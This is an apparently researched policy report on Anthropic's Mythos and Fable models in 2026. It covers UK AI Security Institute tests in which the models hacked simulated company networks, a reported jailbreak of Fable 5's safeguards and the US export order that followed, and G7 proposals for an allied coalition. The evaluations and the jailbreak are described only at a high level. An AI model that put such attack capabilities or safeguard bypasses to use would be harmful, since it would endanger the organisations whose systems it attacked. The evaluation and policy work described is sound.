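On 7 April Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own systems for weaknesses.

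### What the British institute tested

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some observers thought the announcement was a publicity stunt. *That Mythos moment*, from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that governments wanted an independent check. The UK AI Security Institute was well placed to provide one because it had early access to the model and had run the same hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

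The institute began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attack on a company may take dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking control of it requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

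Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably get further. Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery.

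In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). The gain on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally able models would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that test before.

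The institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The change raised the implied annual growth from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though two models are too few to show whether the trend itself had changed.

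All these attacks took place in conditions that favoured the model. The institute told it to attack and gave it network access, nobody was defending the systems, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access. The institute could not say how the model would perform against well-defended systems.

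### Why access became a security question

By June, Glasswing had about 200 participants, including the network equipment maker Cisco and the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. They were in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Some may not have received the model yet, because Anthropic had announced an expansion only at the start of the month. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to be the first EU body with access, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the plan on 1 June, almost eight weeks after the April announcement.

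Those eight weeks mattered because a government without the model can neither measure what an attacker might do with it nor use it to look for flaws in its own hospitals and power stations. Suppose Mythos can find a hole in a Belgian water company's software. If the company has the model, it can find and close the hole. Otherwise it has to hope that someone with access examines the same software and reports the hole before criminals get a comparable model. At the pace the British institute was measuring, criminals could have one within months.

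RUSI warns against overstating the importance of the newest closed models. Open-weight models had narrowed the gap in hacking tests, and an operator's skill and tools also matter a lot. According to Anthropic, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used a model that anyone could buy to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. Many victims of such attacks would gain more from basic precautions than from access to Mythos. The British institute likewise advised organisations to install updates, control who can log in and keep good records.

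The EU's AI Office can legally require access to models under published rules, but RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to a regulator. President Trump's executive order of 2 June instead created a voluntary arrangement in which developers would show certain models to the US government before any other trusted partner saw them. The threshold for including a model was classified. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had made sure that the order did not set up a licensing system, but Anthropic needed a licence ten days after the order.

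### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

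That Friday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards, and the president agreed it was a concern, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

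At 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order. The shutdown seems to have taken longer. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, got his first error message at 9:59 pm.

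The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept access to it, but ENISA learned that it would not get the access it had been promised, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

### Eighteen days offline

The British government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers went to the Commerce Department on Monday. That evening, at the opening dinner of the G7 summit in France, allied representatives and Lutnick discussed restoring access for "trusted partners", according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*.

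An American official told the New York Post for *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), published on Tuesday, that an exemption even for a G7 ally would be "completely illogical". The next day, Stan reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026) that a source close to Trump gave Britain's request for an exemption "zero chance".

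On 26 June, Lutnick first eased the order with a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, which has more safeguards, presumably because the government could vet each Mythos 5 user. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

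Anthropic was no longer the only company affected. Also on 26 June, another developer, evidently OpenAI, released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the promises it had made to give American officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for joint research. Anthropic hoped this arrangement might become a template for international coordination, but it made no such promises to the British institute or any other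 ally.

### The administration's reasons and the critics' case

On the day of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If a jailbreak could turn a public model into a hacking tool, any foreign account might give a hostile intelligence service access to it, and a delay would give American defenders time to prepare. Exempting Britain would have left one such route open, which may be what the official meant by "illogical".

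Nationality is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and the order left Americans free to use Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. Allied defenders also needed time to prepare, and the order took away a tool they could have used to do it.

Critics also doubted that the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had identified. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Neither government nor industry had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It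 would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure.

Others suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the administration denied that the order was connected to that dispute, and that an official said fixing the jailbreak could end the stand-off. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the administration's position less clear by citing the episode as proof that he had been right to throw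 Anthropic out. The controls ended soon after the fix, which supports the official explanation, though Anthropic had also conceded a good deal by then.

Foreign-policy critics were more concerned with the order's effect on allies than with its motive. The administration was also running a programme to persuade other countries to build on American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the willingness to remove the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that officials no longer cared about that strategy. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance. RUSI expects such restrictions to push countries towards their own models or towards open-weight ones,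 many of which are Chinese. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, but such a model would be hard to build, and Britain had no substitute in the short run.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China, but one covering every foreign national was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

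The letter relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when a controlled item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

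Both powers concern exports, and it is far from obvious that using a model counts as one. For example, an engineer in Leeds might send some code to Fable 5, running on a computer in Virginia, and ask what the code does. The model's weights would stay in Virginia, and only the code, the question and a few paragraphs of reply would cross the Atlantic.

The letter treated giving someone remote access as a "release" of controlled technology. The department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority, but there is a clear practical case for this reading, because a foreign intelligence service doesn't need a copy of the weights if it can get attack code through an ordinary account. Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), which is how the order reached Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown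 is sceptical of the legal basis but accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the claim about foreign military intelligence.

Critics could counter this with the department's own advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its export control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, advised that remote use of software on someone else's computers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the bureau already had that power.

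Even if access does count, there are other difficulties. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on AI exports covered models' weights rather than the models themselves, and the Trump administration declined to enforce even that. A regulation tied to a few named countries is also an odd basis for requiring a licence to serve a customer in Canada.

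In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, some members of Congress asked whether the department had met requirements to consult other agencies and give public notice before treating the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

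Judging by the published rules, the critics' reading looks stronger, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under several laws, including the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped the case once the models were available again. The department could therefore send a similar letter about another model, and the company that received it would have to comply before contesting it. Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable alternative, in which the department would publish technical thresholds so that every developer knew which models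 it considered dangerous.

### Mythos 5 and allied testing after the order

Foreign users did not regain access to Mythos 5 as soon as the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its international Glasswing partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but this did not mean that every foreign partner had Mythos 5. Plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were going ahead in early July, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), and the Commerce Department could still withdraw access.

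The UK AI Security Institute had done its most useful work before the order came, testing Mythos Preview in April and May and Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order made no exception for allied governments. While it was in force, the institute would have needed an American licence as well as Anthropic's permission to examine either new model. A Japanese institute trying to check a warning about attacks on power stations would have needed both too.

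Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September after giving it to American bodies for testing but not to the British testing institute, according to the Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ENISA had no access either. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called any British AI strategy that relied on the testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious". One missed test is weak evidence for such a broad forecast. However, the June controls were no longer in force, so the testing institute missed this test because of Anthropic's decision, which it had no legal power to overrule.

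## Proposals for a coalition of democracies at the G7, June 2026

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The US government had cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models the Friday before, and the allies wanted that access restored. Two of the executives who joined the leaders wanted a US-led coalition to set international rules for AI.

### What the leaders agreed

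*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026) lists the nine statements the leaders adopted, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking. None is mainly about frontier AI, which takes up one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported that statement. The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss what AI could mean for the financial sector, productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with the other G7 groups.

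Most of these requests went to financial authorities, including the cyber expert group, whose specialists come from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors. The leaders did not ask anyone to test a model or inspect a developer, and they did not mention foreign access to American models in the paragraph. Elsewhere in the statement they called on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but they were discussing energy and fertiliser.

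President Macron, the host, went further in his closing remarks. He wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten security, but argued that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He said the leaders had agreed to spend the coming months building a platform where a number of democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about AI and security. Ministers would finish the work at a meeting in September, and several leaders would also meet. This was Macron's spoken account of a conversation, and the growth statement contains no such commitment.

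### Lunch with the developers

The conversation took place over a working lunch on the last day. Its theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. France also invited the heads of smaller companies so that every G7 country had a developer at the table: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. India, a guest at the summit, had Sarvam AI. The National reported that President Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis.

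The lunch was closed to the press. Two people who knew about the discussions told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Altman called for an international forum for testing. Nobody made a binding commitment to either proposal.

A testing forum would be much smaller than a coalition. It would need skilled testers and models to test, but not a leader, chip controls or a common view of China. The AI institutes' Network already does some of this work but lacks access to unreleased models. A forum would fill that gap if OpenAI and its competitors gave it such models. If it only compared methods, it would duplicate the Network. It is unclear which kind of forum Altman had in mind.

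Canada said yes to the coalition, according to Constantin's headline, but it was also preparing to manage without one. Prime Minister Mark Carney had told reporters on his way to the summit that the Anthropic shutdown showed a need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Earlier in June, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers, states other than the United States and China with real technical and diplomatic weight, develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. The two policies are compatible, because a government whose supply has just been cut off has reason both to join the group that controls it and to look for a substitute.

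### The trusted partners scheme

The more urgent talks concerned the ban itself. Diplomats described a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the American restrictions, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Delegates raised it mainly with Lutnick, the commerce secretary. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. Another said no statement on the matter was expected at the summit, and none came.

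Access would have depended greatly on whether the trusted partners were countries or companies. If Britain were a partner, every British hospital and bank, as well as the UK AI Security Institute, could presumably apply to use the models. But a Russian intelligence officer with a front company in London might gain access the same way. If the partners were companies, American officials could vet each one, as they did ten days later when they approved a list of American organisations for Mythos 5. That would be safer but much slower. A small water company in Belgium would probably be among the last to be vetted, and allied governments would have no general right to use the models.

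The Europeans argued that access was good for both sides. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that European and American financial systems are interconnected, so a bank in Frankfurt that criminals can break into is also a problem for New York. Reuters noted that no European bank had Mythos at that point. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the technology should be available to all countries but that Europe also had to catch up. Diplomats told The National more bluntly that anyone who did not want China to catch up with American and European technology should let trusted partners exchange their innovations.

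The leaders were still discussing the scheme when the summit ended, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that Macron expected progress within weeks on widening access to the leading American models. Bitter also mentions reports of a US-led coalition that would work through a trusted partner programme. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, so exemptions were no longer needed.

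It is unclear whether officials then dropped the scheme or kept it ready for the next order. At least through the summer, foreign organisations got Mythos much as they had before, through arrangements that Anthropic made with each partner and that the Commerce Department could still interrupt. The scheme alone would not have removed that risk, because Washington can withdraw an exemption as easily as it grants one, unless the two governments have also agreed to require notice, reasons or some form of appeal.

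### The October call and the Paris declaration

The September meeting of ministers is also hard to trace. *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (L'Écho de Laval, 2026) reported in the second half of that month that the G7 was working to set up a body responsible for AI safety. The G7's digital ministers then met online on 20 October as a follow-up to Évian, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026). This may have been the September meeting held late, though the Japanese government's account, which 春夏冬 relays, does not describe it that way.

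The October meeting ended with a chair's statement, in which the host sums up the discussion without binding the others. It did not create a new body. The ministers discussed what developers could do to reduce risks at every stage, including before release, and the need for a coordinated approach to sharing information on risks and incidents. They also considered several ways to strengthen coordination, including a dedicated high-level group.

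The G7 handles this subject through four separate channels: a digital working group, a working group of cybersecurity agencies, the financial supervisors' cyber expert group, and a cyber group that reports to foreign ministers. If a new model could break into the payment software that banks share, the financial supervisors might know which banks were exposed, the cyber agencies how to repair the software, and the diplomats whom to call in Washington, but no G7 body has the job of bringing them together. A high-level group could do that within a day, though it would still have no power over the developer.

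Macron had spoken of a platform for democracies and had hosted Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea at Évian. But when the ministers met in October, these five countries joined only the discussion of protecting children online. The discussion of AI security was limited to the G7, the EU and the OECD. The ministers therefore discussed frontier models without Kenya and South Korea, two members of the Network whose staff had helped to test AI agents.

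The closest thing so far to Macron's platform was the 9 November meeting that produced the Paris declaration. He hosted about fifty politicians, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next morning Government.nl listed nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Four of the nine are G7 members. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign. China, Meta and Google did not sign either, although the head of Google's AI laboratory had asked for a coalition in June.

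Governments and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. The developers promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training. The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. A Japanese official who received a vague warning about power stations would have a clearer idea of whom to ask for details, but the signatories would not be obliged to answer.

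Canada's published copy of the declaration lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas needing urgent results, and the Dutch copy adds verification. Neither explains who would check whom, or with what evidence, though both call for independent evaluation of models. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was weak, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk.

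### What Amodei proposed

Amodei set out his reasons for wanting a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also written in June. He expects that within a year or two AI may amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government with 100 million such minds could put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on drones, and others on weapons research and intelligence. He thinks a country only three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also thinks AI might let an autocracy watch and control its people so thoroughly that they could never remove it. If he is right about both, it matters a great deal who develops such AI first, and he wants democracies to do so.

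His coalition would have six jobs:

- Members would share AI chips and the machines that make them freely with one another, and together deny them to adversaries.
- They would align their rules on the dangers of AI, so that a company could meet one compatible set, and their police and intelligence services would work more closely against misuse.
- They would spread the economic benefits, for example by bringing their approval systems for new medicines closer together.
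- They would defend one another with AI and against it, and make sure that they had enough cyber-defences, drones and classified computing power between them.
- They would reject the use of AI for repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home.
- They would help one another through any employment crisis that AI caused.

Members would align their rules with those Amodei wants for the United States, which are modelled on how governments approve aircraft. A qualified outside tester would have to examine any model above a set amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a government-authorised private body. The government could block a model that failed.

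The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit less natural partners that were ready to meet its standards. More states would want to join as the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out grew, until ideally all had joined. Each would remain sovereign. Outside the coalition, a country such as Brazil might have to build its data centres with weaker chips. As a member, it could buy the best chips in return for testing large models and limiting what its police could do with AI.

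That bargain depends on how good the alternative is. If Chinese chips were nearly as good, Brazil could have most of the benefit without the conditions. The coalition therefore has most to offer while its lead is large, which is one reason why Amodei supports the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills in Congress and wants allies to consider similar laws. It is also a reason to hurry. (Amodei's later essays, in the autumn, put more weight on slowing AI down.)

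This plan does not list founding members or describe how one member would verify that another was keeping its promises. Tests under national law would miss any model that nobody submitted. If France authorised a tester that was lenient with French companies, the other members would have no agreed way to find out.

The United States, as the coalition's leader, would have to change its own laws to meet the condition on repression if the coalition held every applicant to the safeguards Amodei describes. He says that current US law lets agencies buy bulk data about Americans from private brokers, and that Congress should close this gap. Ideally, he would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

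### Two earlier designs

Others had proposed allied coalitions before Amodei did. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny. They argued that the United States should work hard with its allies to keep a democratic advantage in frontier AI. They started with defence, reasoning that a government can't prepare for an attack without knowing what a capable enemy could do with the best models. Officials, they said, should assess the worst cases themselves and develop countermeasures with allied governments and the companies that build the models.

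Haydn Belfield, a British researcher, went much further in a 2025 paper that proposed four institutions. States would regulate frontier AI at home, with reports on how data centres use their chips. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor those national regimes. A chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies would carry out the frontier training runs in a joint public-private project. Belfield thought such a project would be safer and more legitimate than one led by big technology companies or a single state. He thought the four institutions might take years or decades to build.

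| Design | Members and entry | Powers | What it would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikow and co-authors, 2024 | The US and its existing allies, working with developers | Assess threats and prepare defences together | What an enemy could do with the best models |
| Belfield, 2025 | The US and allies run the joint project; other states can import chips once an agency certifies their AI rules | Train frontier models; refuse chips to uncertified states | Each state's regulation, including how data centres use their chips |
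| Amodei, 2026 | Democracies first, then any state that meets the standards | Share and deny chips; align safety rules; defend members | Individual models, under each member's own law |

Belfield's proposal is the only one of the three built around checking what states do. It is also the most demanding, because companies would have to share the work that makes them valuable and Washington would have to let an outside agency judge American regulation. Harack and colleagues noted that a joint project would be easier to verify than most commitments, because every participant can see what the project is doing. Members would still have to find out whether anyone was training a second model elsewhere.

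Zelikow's version would require the least and could start soonest, because the alliances and intelligence channels already exist. But since it would rely on them, a warning about a dangerous model would be subject to the third-party rule, and the partners would gain no new right to examine the model.

### What a coalition could do about outsiders

A coalition can make rules only for its members, but models trained elsewhere can still harm them. If a laboratory in a non-member state released the weights of a model that could help design a virus, strict testing in Paris and Washington would not protect against it. The G7's host has accepted the general point. According to 春夏冬, the October chair's statement describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as inherently global.

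Supporters can partly answer that a state that can't buy the best chips will take longer to build a dangerous model, which gives the coalition time to prepare. With the assumptions used earlier, a site with 100,000 H100-class chips performs 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. An outsider with a fifth of that computing power would need about 145 days, a delay of roughly four months. The delay could be longer in practice, because developers need many smaller runs to learn how to do the big one.

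A four-month gain is useful to a defender who has a plan for using it, but the gain shrinks as training becomes more efficient, and chip controls do nothing about models that already exist. Anthropic's tests in June showed that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that had led Washington to shut down Fable 5. Zelikow's emphasis on defence seems better suited to that sort of danger than restricting access to the supply chain.

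Exclusion also makes verification harder, because most methods need the host state's consent, and a state that the coalition treats as an adversary has no reason to give it. Members would have to rely on satellites, informants, intercepted messages and the records of chip factories. Those records would also become less complete, because a government that can't buy chips openly will smuggle them or make its own, and allies would have no sales records for either.

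Belfield's design reverses this argument by offering chips only to countries that accept inspection. That could persuade a country with large ambitions and no chip industry, and the coalition might then verify far more than governments can today. China is the hard case, because it already makes its own chips and would hardly accept inspectors from a group formed to stay ahead of it. Amodei concedes that some states may never join, but argues that the coalition would still leave democracies best placed to contain them. As a plan for winning a contest, this could succeed, but nobody would be able to confirm that the other side had stopped at an agreed limit.

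### Who gave the G7 the right

The seven countries have about a tenth of the world's people. Bitter, writing for a research group that follows the G7, thinks the G7 has made itself the main forum where rich governments deal with the most powerful AI companies. For Bitter, the question the Évian summit left unanswered is whether the G7 can claim universal legitimacy while excluding China.

The objection is partly moral, because someone in Lagos may lose a job to an American model, or be defrauded by a criminal using one, without their government having had a say in the rules. It is also practical, because governments tend to comply less willingly with rules they didn't help write, particularly if they suspect the rules are meant to keep them behind. China's leaders could present every safety standard the coalition adopted as a trade barrier, and they would sometimes be right, because the same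 alliance would be writing the standards and withholding the chips.

But seven governments can agree on a testing standard much faster than 190 can, and others can adopt it later. The G7 has done this before with the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code for developers that it began in 2023. Its "friends group" had 69 countries and the EU by August 2026, and 31 organisations had reported under the latest version of its reporting framework by October, up from 19 in the first round, according to 春夏冬. Amodei's plan also lets outsiders join once they meet the standards.

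Joining later is still worth less than helping to write the rules. In the Network, Kenya's staff wrote test tasks that Singapore then ran and scored, which suggests how the work tends to be divided. To be more than a rich countries' club, a coalition could give new members a vote on the standards and a share of the testing. None of the three designs, as described so far, depends on this, and the founders would have to give up some control to offer it.

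Governments have not applied a democratic test very strictly either. Bahrain, a monarchy, signed the Paris declaration on its first day, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are in Pax Silica. There may be good reasons to include the Gulf states, since they have the energy and money for large data centres, but including them makes it harder to tell China that it is left out because of its political system.

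France itself took a different approach to trade and financial imbalances that month. Six days before the AI lunch, Macron included China in a video conference on the subject with the G7 and its partners. He described it as the first such meeting in over 20 years. France invited China because it was part of the problem. The same reasoning could apply to AI, although talks on AI might require governments to reveal how they train their models, a risk that trade talks don't carry.

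### Dependence on Washington

The allies at Évian worried most immediately about the coalition's proposed leader, the United States. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Chan that Europe and Canada "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if someone cuts them off from advanced models. The order of 12 June had just shown how this could happen. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) criticises the developers for coming to France to ask for global rules while American strategic interests were increasingly shaping them. A US-led coalition could make this dependence permanent, because members would adopt American technology, turn away Chinese suppliers and then have no alternative if Washington changed its mind.

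A supporter could answer that the allies already depend on American models, and that a formal coalition would at least give them written commitments. This is a good argument for a coalition with the right terms. Members might promise not to cut off one another's access without, say, 30 days' notice and a stated reason, except in emergencies. Allied institutes might keep access to a restricted model for testing even when ordinary users lost it.

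Amodei's essay does not discuss such terms. He does recognize the danger at home, since he wants any government power to block a model to come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Britain and Japan would need the same protection from Washington, and within days of the order they had a specific reason to want it.

Washington needs the Netherlands and Japan to refuse Chinese orders for chipmaking machines, which gives the two governments leverage. They could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. Both countries would lose sales under Amodei's plan, so there is a fair case for compensating them. Countries with less to offer, such as Canada, would have to build an alternative or rely on others to negotiate the guarantee.

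Bitter expects the other G7 members to cooperate with the United States while spending heavily on independence from it, and doubts only whether they can sustain both. The two aims compete for money and engineers. They also affect each other's chances of success, because an ally with a decent model of its own is better placed to complain when it loses access to someone else's.

### A plan from a company that would benefit

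Anthropic would gain from much of what Amodei proposed. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a coalition that discouraged Chinese technology would give American developers a large market with fewer rivals. Anthropic can also afford mandatory testing more easily than smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Google's Hassabis made the same request at the lunch, and his company is in a similar position. In the week of the summit, Anthropic had two models offline on the US government's orders, which made it a bad time for the company to suggest that anyone other than the United States should lead.

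None of this shows that the plan is wrong. The testing rules would also let governments block Anthropic's own models, which a company interested only in sales would be unlikely to propose. Macron, who has a French developer to protect, reached a similar conclusion about cooperation between democracies. Zelikow and his co-authors had made the case for a coalition a year and a half earlier, but they are not fully independent of Amodei, who thanks two of them, Cuéllar and Matheny, for comments on his draft.

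It is more useful to judge the company by whether it accepts the parts of the plan that burden it than by its motives. Its record so far is mixed. Anthropic signed the Paris declaration, which includes promises on outside evaluation and shutdown. But less than three months after asking for coordinated rules among democracies, it had released Mythos 5.1, which American bodies had tested but the British institute had not. That is consistent with a US-led coalition, and may be roughly what other members could expect from one if testing stayed voluntary.

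## What the Five Eyes and other partners agreed in 2026

The governments that discussed a new coalition at Évian already belonged to several older groups, which published a good deal about AI in 2026. Most of this material advises companies and public bodies on how to protect themselves. The governments promised one another much less, and the exact wording of their promises matters. In the main texts, ministers "committed" to one thing and "discussed" another, and officials are still "exploring" a third.

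| Date | Text | Who agreed it | What they promised one another | What they only discussed or will explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
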